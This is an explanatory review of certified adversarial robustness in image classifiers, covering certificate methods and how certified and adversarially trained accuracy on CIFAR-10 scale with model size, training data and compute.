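# How certified robustness scales with model capacity, data and compute

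## What certified accuracy measures and what a scaling law is

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Neural networks do this very well on ordinary pictures, but an attacker who can compute how a network's scores respond to each pixel can usually find a change, too small for a person to notice, that flips the label. Researchers call the altered pictures adversarial examples. Most defences against them are empirical, meaning that the network withstood the attacks its designers tried, and stronger attacks later broke many of these defences. A certified classifier comes with a mathematical proof for each image that no perturbation below a stated size can change the prediction.

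The proof comes with lower accuracy. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) puts the best accuracy on unaltered test images at about 100% for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Certified networks score well below that even for tiny perturbations. It is an open question whether larger networks, more training images and more computation would close the gap, and answering it requires some care about what the percentages count.

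### Bracketing the true robustness of a network

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that a network classifies correctly. Robustness is defined relative to a radius ε, the size of the largest perturbation considered. The true robust accuracy at ε is the share of test images for which the network returns the correct label on every input within distance ε of the image, including the image itself.

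Nobody can compute that number for a large network. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on certified networks by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), explains that checking every input in the neighbourhood exactly is an NP-complete problem for common networks. Researchers therefore bound the number from above and below.

Empirical robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly after the attacks that were tried. It is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because a successful attack produces an actual misclassified image, but a failed attack doesn't prove that no such image exists. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with a handwritten eight. A standard attack ran 200 steps from each of ten random starting points, and the network still labelled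 the worst image the attack found as an eight. Exhaustive search within the same radius found an image that the network labelled as a two.

Certificates give the lower side. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that a proof covers out to ε. Papers also call it certified robust accuracy or verified robust accuracy. If the proof method is sound, every image in that share really is robust, so certified accuracy cannot exceed true robust accuracy. It can fall short, because most affordable methods are incomplete: they sometimes fail to find a proof for an image that is in fact safe. Gowal and colleagues gave an exact solver ten minutes per image, tried a cheaper method if time ran out, and counted whatever remained undecided as a failure. The quantities therefore line up as

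certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy ≤ clean accuracy.

Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate proves a prediction is stable, but the prediction can still be wrong, which is why certified accuracy counts only correct predictions. The proofs also assume exact real numbers, while the software that checks them uses rounded ones. The tutorial describes a demonstration in which a flawed certifier passed 98.42% of the test images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, at a radius where attacks found more adversarial examples than any sound certificate would allow.

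### A certificate from a bounded slope

The robustness proofs that need the least computation come from limiting how steeply a network's output can change. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by some distance moves the output by at most L times that distance. In *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) used this property to certify robustness.

Measure distances in the ordinary straight-line sense, the ℓ2 norm. Let s be the score of the winning class and t the score of some other class, and add a perturbation δ to the image. Suppose s changes by a and t changes by b. Both are entries in the list of score changes, and the length of that list is at most L‖δ‖, so

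a² + b² ≤ L²‖δ‖².

The lead s − t shrinks by b − a. Under this constraint the shrinkage is greatest when the two changes are equal and opposite, with the winner falling by L‖δ‖/√2 and the rival rising by the same amount. The lead can therefore shrink by at most √2·L‖δ‖. Call the lead over the closest rival the margin, M. As long as √2·L‖δ‖ stays below M, no rival can overtake, which gives

certified radius = M / (√2·L).

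For a network with L = 1 and a radius of ε = 36/255, or about 0.141, the margin must exceed √2 × 0.141, or about 0.20. Brau and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image for which a network with L = 1 yields a certified radius of about 0.24, so by the formula its margin must be about 0.34. That is enough to certify the image at 36/255 but not at 72/255, where the required margin is about 0.40, although the image may well be robust there. On the same image, an ordinary network had a margin of 10.2, thirty times as large, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07, so a large margin doesn't guarantee robustness without a bound on the slope.

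Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of a network's layers gives an upper bound on the constant of the whole network, so a network built entirely from layers with constant 1 has a constant of at most 1. For a network trained in the ordinary way, this product greatly overestimates the real constant. Tsuzuku and colleagues found that their computed bound was 39.9 times an estimate of the network's real constant, and that training with the margin requirement built into the loss cut this ratio to 1.42. In the network trained that way, the smallest adversarial perturbation their attack found was, at the median, 1.72 times the certified radius, and the true radius lies between the two.

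### Boxes and noise

Bound propagation instead passes a whole set of inputs through the network and bounds the possible outputs. The simplest form, interval bound propagation (IBP), computes a lower and an upper bound on each neuron's value. Take a neuron that computes 2x₁ − x₂, where x₁ is 1, x₂ is 2 and an attacker can change each by up to 0.1. The centre of the output interval is 2×1 − 2 = 0. Its half-width is the sum of the input half-widths weighted by the absolute values of the weights, 2×0.1 + 1×0.1 = 0.3. The output therefore lies between −0.3 and 0.3, and the usual activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, narrows this to between 0 and 0.3. IBP repeats this layer by layer. If the lower bound on the correct class's score exceeds the upper bound on every other class's score, the image is certified.

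The interval is exact for this one neuron, but later intervals can be too wide because the method treats neurons as if they could vary independently. For example, if two neurons both copy x₁, each lies between 0.9 and 1.1. A later neuron that subtracts one from the other always outputs 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2. These errors accumulate with depth. Gowal and colleagues found that training with a loss that uses the worst-case scores from the intervals can largely remove the problem, because it leads to weights that give fairly tight intervals. Computing the bounds takes only about as much computation as running the network twice.

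Randomized smoothing changes how one queries a network and leaves its internals alone. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), the user adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, runs the base network on each and takes the majority label. If the base network returns the top class with probability p and the runner-up with probability q under this noise, the majority label cannot change within an ℓ2 radius of (σ/2)·[Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)], where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With σ = 0.25, p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the radius is about 0.32. Because p and q cannot be computed exactly, Cohen and colleagues estimated them from 100,000 noisy copies per image, which takes a lot of compute, and accepted a 0.1% chance that a stated radius was wrong. This is still a Lipschitz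 certificate because, as Brau and colleagues point out, the smoothed probability of each class, once passed through Φ⁻¹, has Lipschitz constant 1/σ for any base network.

### Why the radius has to travel with the number

Radii are often written as fractions of 255 because pixel values run from 0 to 255. Work on Lipschitz-constrained networks mostly reports ℓ2 radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, and work on smoothing often uses an ℓ2 radius of 1 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Bound propagation usually uses the ℓ∞ norm, which limits the change to each pixel value separately, with radii of 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training, which trains on attacked images but doesn't certify robustness, also commonly uses an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

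Certified accuracy falls as the radius grows, and it falls at different rates for different networks. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, compare their own Lipschitz-constrained design with earlier ones on CIFAR-10, among them a 2022 design called AOL. These are the figures, in per cent, for networks trained without generated images:

| Network | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
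| AOL Large, 136M parameters | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| LipNeXt, 256M parameters | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |

LipNeXt leads by nine points at the smallest radius and trails by almost six at the largest, so which network is more robust depends on the radius.

Certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, which a typical Lipschitz certificate covers, cannot be compared with certified accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 by converting between norms, because neither set of perturbations contains the other. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, counting the colours separately. Shifting every value by 8/255 produces an ℓ2 perturbation of 1.74, about twelve times the ℓ2 radius. But the ℓ2 radius allows a single value to change by 36/255, which exceeds the ℓ∞ limit.

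### The gaps that scale might close

People speak loosely of "the gap" in certified robustness, and they can mean several quantities that respond to different remedies.

For one network at one radius, the gap between certified and empirical robust accuracy is the uncertainty in its true robust accuracy. Part of the gap comes from robust predictions that the verifier fails to prove, and part from adversarial examples that the attacks miss. A better verifier can narrow the gap without changing the network. Comparisons between networks are harder to interpret because training also differs. At ℓ∞ radius 8/255 on CIFAR-10, Gowal and colleagues certified 32% in 2018 and Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% under attack in 2024, but that 42-point difference also includes six years of progress in training.

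The gap between a network's clean accuracy and its certified accuracy consists of images that it classifies correctly but without a sufficient margin to certify. The largest CIFAR-10 network of Hu and colleagues, trained with generated images, has a clean accuracy of 92.7%. Its certified accuracy is 81.7% at a radius of 36/255 and 55.8% at 108/255, which leaves gaps of 11 and 37 points. Shrinking the gap is a poor target on its own, since a classifier that labels every image "cat" has no gap but only 10% accuracy, both clean and certified at every radius.

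The remaining gap is between certified accuracy and the clean accuracy of an unconstrained network, which is what a user gives up to get a proof. For the same network at 36/255, this gap is about 18 points. Roughly 7 are lost because the constrained network is less accurate on clean images, and the other 11 because it classifies some images correctly but with too small a margin to certify. Compute alone would have to close both parts of the gap to bring certified accuracy up to clean accuracy.

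### The shape of a scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's performance from the resources that went into it. The most widely used form comes from language modelling, from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper by Hoffmann and colleagues behind the Chinchilla model:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

Here L is the loss on test data, the average penalty for wrong or unconfident predictions (no longer the Lipschitz constant). N is the number of parameters and D the number of training examples. The first term is the loss due to the network's finite size, and the second is the loss due to finite data. E is the loss that would remain if both were infinite. A, B, α, β and E are estimated by fitting the formula to many training runs. If α is 0.35, doubling N reduces the first term by about a fifth and doesn't change the other two.

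Training compute depends on both model size and the amount of data. Processing one example takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and computing how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations. Training a model with N parameters on D examples therefore takes roughly 6ND operations. Image networks reuse each weight at many positions in the picture, which changes the multiplier. So does adversarial training, which repeats the calculation for every attack step. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that this makes a training step take nine times as much compute. In both cases, compute stays proportional to ND.

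In the scaling law, D is the number of distinct training images, but compute depends on how many times the network sees an image, including repeats. The two counts were nearly equal for Bartoldson and colleagues, who generated enough synthetic images that a network would see almost every one only once. In certified training, they often differ greatly. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, usually trained their final networks for 3,000 passes over the data, which for CIFAR-10 means 150 million presentations of 50,000 distinct images.

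With compute fixed at C, a larger network means fewer examples. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) minimises the loss by substituting D = C/(cN), where c is the multiplier, and setting the derivative with respect to N to zero. The best network size then grows as C^(β/(α+β)), and the loss above the floor shrinks as C^(−αβ/(α+β)). When the two exponents are equal, parameters and data should both grow as the square root of compute, and *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found almost exactly that for diffusion language models. With α = β = 0.35, ten times the compute removes only a third of the loss above the floor, and halving that loss takes about fifty times the compute.

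Fitted constants can be unreliable. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the original fit and found that the published constants did not match the data. The stated confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 experiments, and the original team had probably run fewer than 500. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 scaling-law papers, found that choices in training setup and curve fitting can change the conclusions. The choice of formula can also matter. In *Skaling* (2026), on one selection of training runs, the additive form above had errors about six times as large at the farthest extrapolation as a form that couples N and D. On a fuller selection, the two forms did about equally well. These findings all come from language models, where there are far more training runs to fit than there have ever been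 for certified robustness.

Scaling laws are harder to fit to accuracy than to loss because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement by Prach and Lampert that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5 percentage points of certified accuracy, which is a straight line on a plot with a logarithmic data axis. If that trend continued, a network at 80% would reach 100% after four doublings. The gains must shrink before then, and accuracy may level off well below 100%. One solution is to fit the law to the loss and convert the predicted loss to accuracy, as Bartoldson and colleagues did for adversarial training. Their accuracy curve levels off near 90%.

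The margin certificate suggests why certified accuracy in particular should follow a curve rather than a straight line as scale increases. Certified accuracy counts the images whose margin exceeds a threshold. If scale raises all the margins smoothly, the count rises slowly while few images are near the threshold, quickly as most of them cross it, and slowly again when only the hard ones remain. Measurements that fall on a straight line may come from the middle of such a curve, where they give very little information about the accuracy at which it levels off.

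## The scaling laws fitted to adversarially trained networks

Researchers need many training runs at widely spaced scales to find the level at which an accuracy curve flattens. Bartoldson and colleagues did such runs for adversarial training on CIFAR-10, and the curve they fitted in 2024 is the obvious comparison for any trend in certified accuracy.

In adversarial training, each step begins with an attack on the training image. The usual attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly shifts every pixel value in the direction that raises the network's loss and trims any change that exceeds the allowed radius. The network then learns from the perturbed image. Brau and colleagues point out that training minimises only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, because the attack can miss the worst perturbation. Researchers usually measure the trained network's empirical robust accuracy with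 AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks.

### 233 combinations of network and data

The runs covered eight WideResNets with 6M to 316M parameters. WideResNets are convolutional networks available in many depths and widths. Every network was trained against perturbations of up to 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, with ten attack steps per image.

The training images came from generative models, mostly diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture over a series of steps. Bartoldson and colleagues varied image quality by changing the generator and the number of steps. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero when they match. One diffusion model scored 35.54 with five steps and 1.82 with twenty, and the best of the seven settings scored 1.65. The datasets ranged from 5M to 100M images, though for three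 of the seven settings the largest had 30M.

The loss in this study is the ordinary loss on the clean image plus five times a penalty for any change in the network's output under attack. To save compute, the team evaluated most networks with a 40-step PGD attack, which gives accuracies about one point higher than AutoAttack does.

The formula they fitted adds image quality to the additive form used for language models. With their constants filled in, it reads

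L = 6.69/N^0.24 + B′/D^0.23 + E′,

where B′ = 9.89·(1 + FID)^−0.28 and E′ = 0.48·(1 + FID)^0.16.

With perfect images the FID is zero, so B′ is 9.89 and the floor E′ is 0.48. Worse images raise the floor and lower B′, so the loss levels off at a higher value and additional images reduce it less. The floor is 0.56 at an FID of 1.65 and 0.74 at an FID of 14.26, which the same diffusion model reaches with six steps.

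The team first estimated five constants from 40 runs on the best images. Holding these fixed, they then estimated the two quality exponents from runs on images of three other qualities. The formula accurately predicted the losses for two qualities not used in the fit, which is better evidence than a close fit to the runs that produced the constants. It did poorly on the worst images. The team left out small networks trained on large sets of good images because their losses were higher than the formula predicts, although including them barely changed the constants. A more complicated formula, which limits how much additional images of a given quality can help, fitted all seven qualities at once and led to similar recommendations.

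### Dividing a compute budget

A training run takes about 7822·N·D FLOPs, compared with 6·N·D for a language model. Adversarial training accounts for a factor of nine because each step takes as much compute as 27 forward passes instead of three: 21 to find the perturbation and six to learn from it. The remaining factor, about 145, is the average number of positions at which a WideResNet applies each weight to a CIFAR-10 image. The formula's error never exceeded 1% across more than 9,000 measurements.

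The network size and number of images that minimise the loss under this rule both grow as powers of compute. For the worst images, the exponents were 0.73 for parameters and 0.27 for images. Adding poor images helps little, so most extra compute should go into a bigger network. For images with an FID of 1.76, Bartoldson and colleagues got exponents of 0.56 for parameters and 0.43 for images by tracing the lowest points of the training curves, and 0.48 and 0.52 from the formula. When the images are good, the network and dataset should therefore grow at about the same rate, as in language modelling.

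Dividing a budget of 10^21 FLOPs by 7822 gives N·D ≈ 1.3·10^17, which is enough for 320M parameters and 400M images, for example. The constants for the best generated images put the optimum closer to 200M parameters and 640M images, but the loss is so flat around the optimum that the two predicted accuracies differ by less than a tenth of a point. The team calculates that training a network half the optimal size to the same loss takes only about 10% more compute, and the smaller network then takes less compute to run.

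A leading network from 2023, with 267M parameters, reached 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack. With the same training compute, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a 79M-parameter network on more images and reached 71.59%. Their largest run used 366M parameters and 500M image presentations, drawn from 300M distinct generated images with one real photograph mixed in for every seven generated ones. It reached 73.71% under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean images.

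By the rule for estimating compute, that run took about 1.4·10^21 FLOPs, roughly six times as much as the largest run used to fit the constants. The formula predicts about 73% for it, so the formula extrapolated well to six times the compute.

### Where the curve flattens

To convert losses into accuracies, the team fitted a straight line, accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496·L, to the networks trained on their best images. I used the formula with the published constants to calculate the losses, then used this line to convert them into the accuracies below, in per cent, assuming the optimal network size and dataset for each budget. These accuracies are for the 40-step attack and would be about one percentage point lower under AutoAttack.

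| Training compute (FLOPs) | Best generated images (FID 1.65) | Perfect images (FID 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 73 | 78 |
| 10^22 | 76 | 81 |
| 10^24 | 79 | 84 |
| 10^27 | 82 | 87 |
| 10^30 | 83 | 89 |
| Unlimited | 84 | 90 |

The plateau near 90% in the right-hand column assumes an unlimited supply of generated images that match the real ones perfectly. With the best generator in the study, the plateau is about 84%, so a perfect generator would raise it by about six points. Starting from 10^21 FLOPs with the best existing images, gaining six points takes about 1,000 times the compute.

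Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance (about 90%) would take roughly 10^30 FLOPs, even with perfect images. That is about 700 million times the compute of their largest run, and would take 25,000 AI chips current in 2024 about 3,000 years. With the rounded constants they published, the curve reaches 89% at 10^30 FLOPs and levels off just under the human figure of 90.46%, so 10^30 is best read as the scale at which the curve has almost flattened.

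The exponent is very uncertain because the curve is nearly flat in this region. With perfect images, the formula gives about 10^26.4 FLOPs for 87% accuracy and 10^31.1 for 89%, a 50,000-fold increase. The height of the plateau is also uncertain. The team's more complicated formula has a loss floor of 0.52 instead of 0.48, and the same line converts a loss of 0.52 to 87% accuracy. Using the line at the plateau also means extrapolating well outside its fitted range, since the best network in the fit had a loss of about 0.73 by the formula, compared with 0.48 at the plateau. The line cannot hold all the way to zero loss, where it gives an accuracy of 126%.

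The curve gives much firmer support to a more modest conclusion, that adding compute alone looks like a poor way to gain 15 points. On the best generated images, it predicts that the first tenfold increase in compute beyond 10^21 FLOPs adds about 2.5 points and the next adds about two. Those predictions lie close to scales that the team tested.

### Images that no longer match their labels

Bartoldson and colleagues examined the images to see whether they could explain the floor in the fitted loss, which could also come from a flaw in the formula. AutoAttack had fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three people classified the attacked versions of these images, then the clean originals. GPT-4, a language model that can read images, also classified the attacked versions.

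The three people classified about 64% of the attacked images correctly on average, and GPT-4 classified 44% correctly. Assuming people would also classify correctly all 7,371 images on which the network withstood the attack, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted plateau.

The team called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one rater did so with high confidence. By this test, 727 images were invalid. Most were ambiguous, with no clear object of the right class. In the other 39%, the attack had made the image look like a different class, and most raters made the same mistake as the network. One attacked horse, for example, looks like a dog. The benchmark still treats the original label as correct, so it marks a network wrong for agreeing with people. Without the 727 images, the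 best network's accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the human average rises to 96.46%.

If the explanation is right, some of the missing accuracy is due to the radius, because 8/255 is large enough for an attacker to redraw parts of a tiny image. This limit would also apply to certified accuracy in the same norm at the same radius, and it should be higher at smaller radii.

The evidence for this is thin, though. All three raters belonged to the research team. Their average accuracy on the clean originals was at most about 89%, so some of their errors were not caused by the attack. The 90.46% figure also depends on assuming that people would make no mistakes on the other 7,371 images. Finally, the attack was aimed at a network, and Bartoldson and colleagues note that the figures don't measure how people would do if an attacker could optimise against them directly.

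The close match between the human average and the plateau is also weaker evidence than it looks. The human average was measured on images made to fool a network with 74% robust accuracy, while the plateau is an extrapolation that could easily move by three points. Earlier work that the team cites found that people are fooled more easily when the attacked network is robust, so the share of invalid images may well change as networks improve. The study makes a good case that invalid images are common enough to matter, but it doesn't establish that they account for the whole plateau.

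### A flatter curve from a smaller study

In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) studied the same question on the same dataset and at the same radius, and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They trained 320 networks, combining four WideResNet sizes (36M to 266M parameters), two loss functions, two activation functions and five attack strengths, from one to ten steps. They trained each network for either 100 passes over the data or 400 passes with weight averaging, using either no generated images or 1M.

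They sorted the runs into 19 bins by training compute, took the best AutoAttack accuracy in each bin and fitted a power law directly to accuracy:

accuracy = C·FLOPs^0.01.

With this exponent, ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by 10^0.01, or about 1.023. A network at 60% would reach 61.4%, and getting it to 90% would take 10^17.6 times the compute. The published exponent is given to only one significant digit, so the true value could be 0.014, which would reduce the required increase to a still infeasible 10^12.6 times. Carbon emissions grew almost in proportion to compute, with an exponent of 0.95. Debenedetti and colleagues concluded that scaling compute is neither an effective nor an efficient route to robustness.

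The next year's results were much better than this power law predicts. The best of the 320 networks reached 60.14%. By the compute rule above, the runs that used the most compute took around 4·10^19 FLOPs, if one pass means 50,000 images. The record run of 2024 used about 30 to 35 times as much and reached 73.71%, while the power law predicts about 62% for that amount of compute.

The main reason for the discrepancy is probably the data. Debenedetti and colleagues used additional compute for larger networks, stronger attacks and longer training, but at most 1M generated images. In the formula of Bartoldson and colleagues, the data term for 1M distinct images is about 0.3, roughly five times the term for the largest network's finite size. The formula was fitted only to larger datasets, so this ratio is a rough guide. When data is the bottleneck, using more compute for anything else helps little.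 Consistent with this, Debenedetti and colleagues found that accuracy grew considerably faster with compute in the runs that used generated images, and they recommended more work on generated data.

The study fits a power law in accuracy, which has no ceiling and so cannot locate a plateau. Its networks may also have fallen short of what their recipes could deliver. With one 2021 recipe, the team got 59.92% accuracy despite careful checking, compared with the published 63.58%. A low frontier doesn't by itself imply a low slope, but it makes the fitted exponent harder to trust. The study also reports no confidence intervals.

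Both studies still conclude that using more compute with existing methods will not achieve human-level robustness on CIFAR-10. They aren't fully independent, since Bhavya Kailkhura of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is an author of both.

### Results since 2024

RobustBench, the public leaderboard for networks under AutoAttack, still ranked the 73.71% network first in April 2026. The closest challenger, MeanSparse, adds an operation to that same network after training. It scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack designed to get around the added operation reduced this to 73.10%, below the original network's score. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the RobustBench figure for another MeanSparse network also fell, from 44.78% to 42.25%. A gain of a point or two under a fixed set of attacks may therefore not mean that a network is more robust. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel,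 2026), a survey of 186 networks from the leaderboard, nevertheless ranks MeanSparse first on CIFAR-10 by its original score.

One higher published result doesn't appear on the leaderboard. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, replaced the WideResNet with a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and learns how they relate. Their best network reached 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack and 95.76% on clean images.

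Their runs also separate size from training time:

| Network | Training epochs | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/2 | 2,000 | 94.35 | 71.31 |
| ViT-L/2 (larger) | 2,000 | 94.75 | 72.17 |
| ViT-B/2 | 6,000 | 94.92 | 72.52 |
| ViT-L/2 (larger) | 10,000 | 95.76 | 74.97 |

The larger network gained 0.9 points at equal training time, and training the smaller one three times as long gained 1.2. Using the larger network with five times the training gained 3.7. Based on the reported training speeds, that last run used very roughly 2·10^21 FLOPs. The WideResNet formula predicts about 73% for that budget, so the change of architecture may have added a couple of points. Four runs are too few to fit a new law, and they don't show whether transformers have a lower floor or just approach the old one faster.

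Robust networks are also still less accurate than ordinary ones on clean images. Bunzel calculated that the ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks average 93.65% clean accuracy, almost six points below the best ordinary network. On ImageNet, at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255, the ten most robust trail by 13 points.

Scaling may have more room to improve robustness on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet networks in Bunzel's survey range from about 26% to 64% accuracy under attack. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), a very large vision transformer trained adversarially on DataComp-1B, a web-scale image collection, beat the previous ℓ∞ record by 11.4 points, a far larger gain than any on CIFAR-10 since 2021. But the method also reduced the compute needed for each training step, so the result doesn't show how much a given increase in compute improves robustness.

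*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) fits a scaling law to ImageNet-scale networks. Average attack success falls by 13.4 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters, from nearly 50% for a small network to below 15% for one of the largest. The average covers random perturbations, masks laid over the picture, and standard sets of corrupted or restyled images. None of these tests searches for the worst perturbation of a particular image, so the trend is weak evidence about accuracy under AutoAttack and no evidence about certified robustness.

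*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measured how much compute language models need to reach a fixed level of robustness. It adversarially trained spam classifiers built on Pythia, a family of open language models, until a strong text attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. The compute needed grew as model size raised to a power between 0.55 and 0.66, depending on which size was left out of the fit. A model ten times as large would therefore need about four times the defence compute but ten times the pretraining compute, so defence compute shrinks relative to pretraining compute as models grow. The result holds for one attack and a modest target. When the training used a weaker attack, no model reached the target.

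*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that using more compute at test time, rather than in training, made models that take both images and text as input considerably more robust, provided that they had been trained to follow security instructions on unfamiliar attacked inputs. Similarly, the gain from additional training compute on CIFAR-10 depends on the supply of good images.

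## How certified accuracy grows with the number of training images

Prach and Lampert measured the effect of training set size by training Lipschitz-constrained networks on fewer images and comparing their certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. The five-point gain per doubling mentioned earlier comes from their CIFAR-10 runs. They also tried to explain why the gains take this form, and argued that a shortage of data is the main reason certified networks perform so poorly.

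### Five points per doubling

The subsets ranged from 48 images to the full 50,000. An epoch (one pass over the data) takes less compute on a smaller subset, so Prach and Lampert increased the number of epochs in inverse proportion to subset size to keep the comparison fair. If the full set gets 3,000 epochs, a subset of 3,125 images gets 48,000.

They trained two kinds of Lipschitz-constrained network. One was a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in the picture. The other was an eight-layer perceptron, which connects every neuron to every neuron in the next layer and has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. Both networks rescale each layer's weights to keep the layer's Lipschitz constant at or below 1. They tuned only the peak learning rate.

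The convolutional network trained on all 50,000 images had a certified accuracy of 62% on the test set. If accuracy fell five points each time the number of images was halved, it would reach 12% after ten halvings, at 48 images. Chance level is 10%, so this steady decline would cover nearly the whole range between 62% and chance before it had to level off.

The team saw that bend on CIFAR-100, where the curve starts out almost flat and certified accuracy is still low with all 50,000 images. On MNIST, a few images already give high certified accuracy, and the curve flattens as it nears 100%. Together, the three datasets trace an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid) when the number of images is plotted on a logarithmic scale.

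No single dataset covers the whole curve, though. The top of the S comes entirely from MNIST, whose handwritten digits are much easier to classify than photographs, so the MNIST results don't show the accuracy at which CIFAR-10 would level off. Prach and Lampert also didn't fit a formula to the curve or give an error range for the five points.

With long enough training, the perceptron did about as well as the convolutional network on all three datasets. This was unexpected because convolution is a big advantage in ordinary image classification. If two such different networks gain about equally from more images, the slope probably depends more on the data than on the details of the architecture.

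### More passes over the same images

Prach and Lampert tested whether compute could substitute for data by keeping all 50,000 images and varying only the number of epochs, from 24 to 30,000. Certified accuracy improved with longer training, but the curves flattened. All the plotted values lie between roughly 40% and 65%, so a 1,250-fold increase in compute added at most about 25 points. That increase is slightly more than ten doublings, and ten doublings of data added about 50 points.

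This comparison slightly favors data over compute, because a network trained on 50,000 images for 24 epochs is already a reasonable classifier, while one trained on only 48 images can't be. At the top ends of the curves, which are easier to compare, the last doubling of the data still added about five points, and the last doublings of the epochs added much less. Similarly, in adversarial training, Debenedetti and colleagues gained little from extra compute when they had at most a million generated images.

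The control uses the additional compute only for more epochs, not for larger networks, so it doesn't test compute in general. Prach and Lampert also expect additional epochs to help more when there are more images. The control covers only the full training set, while the small subsets in the main experiment got far more than 30,000 epochs. If such long training hurts a network that sees only a few hundred images, the measured gain from adding data is somewhat too large.

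### Up to a million generated images

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so testing the trend beyond that size requires images from elsewhere. Prach and Lampert trained on subsets of a million images that another team had generated with a diffusion model. This time they kept the number of epochs at 3,000, so compute grew with the data. With all million images, a network processed three billion images during training, counting repeats, which is 20 times as many as with the full CIFAR-10 training set.

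Certified accuracy kept rising past 50,000 images, but the gains eventually faded for both Lipschitz-constrained networks, even though each larger dataset also came with more compute. The team cites an earlier Lipschitz-constrained network that reached 78.1% with a million generated images and a carefully designed training procedure. A million images can therefore support higher certified accuracy than these two networks reached.

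Prach and Lampert suggest that the gains fade because their networks stayed the same size and because generated images may be worse than real ones. An additive scaling law predicts that gains from data fade when network size is fixed, but the experiment can't separate this effect from that of image quality. The 78.1% network doesn't show which explanation is right either, because its designers filtered the generated images with a model trained on 940 million images, so the network benefited indirectly from far more than a million images.

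### Nearest neighbours and the logarithm

Prach and Lampert say they don't know why certified accuracy grows with the logarithm of the dataset size. They offer two intuitions, both based on the idea that a network classifies a test image well when it has seen a similar training image.

For the first, suppose the answer depends only on the single most similar training image. If the images arrive in random order, the nth has a 1/n chance of being the closest so far. As the dataset grows from n₁ to n₂ images, the expected number of times the closest image changes is

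1/(n₁+1) + 1/(n₁+2) + … + 1/n₂ ≈ ln(n₂/n₁).

Each doubling therefore produces about ln 2 ≈ 0.69 changes, whether the dataset grows from 50 images to 100 or from 25,000 to 50,000. If every change helps by the same amount on average, accuracy rises by a constant number of points per doubling. The gains shrink if later changes help less, so Prach and Lampert treat this constant gain as an upper limit. Using several neighbours instead of one multiplies the number of changes by a constant.

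The second intuition uses the distance to the nearest training image. Let p be the probability that a random image lies within distance r of the test image, and assume that

p = c·r^d*

for some constant c. The exponent d* is the intrinsic dimension of the data, roughly the number of independent ways in which the images vary. Points scattered on a sheet of paper have an intrinsic dimension of 2 even though the paper sits in a three-dimensional room, because doubling the radius around a point takes in four times as many neighbours.

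With n training images, the expected number within distance r is np. The chance that at least one lies that close is at most one half when np = 1/2, and more than one half when np = 1. The median distance to the nearest image, r*, must lie between the corresponding radii:

(1/(2cn))^(1/d*) ≤ r* ≤ (1/(cn))^(1/d*).

So the distance r* to the nearest image shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d*), which equals exp(−ln n/d*). When ln n is much smaller than d*, this is close to 1 − ln n/d*, so the distance falls along a nearly straight line in ln n. If certified accuracy rises at a steady rate as the distance shrinks, it must also follow a nearly straight line in ln n.

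The team measured these distances on CIFAR-10 and found that they fall about linearly with the logarithm of the number of images. The measurements give an intrinsic dimension of about 28, far below the 3,072 pixel values in each image. At that dimension, doubling the dataset brings the nearest image only 2.4% closer.

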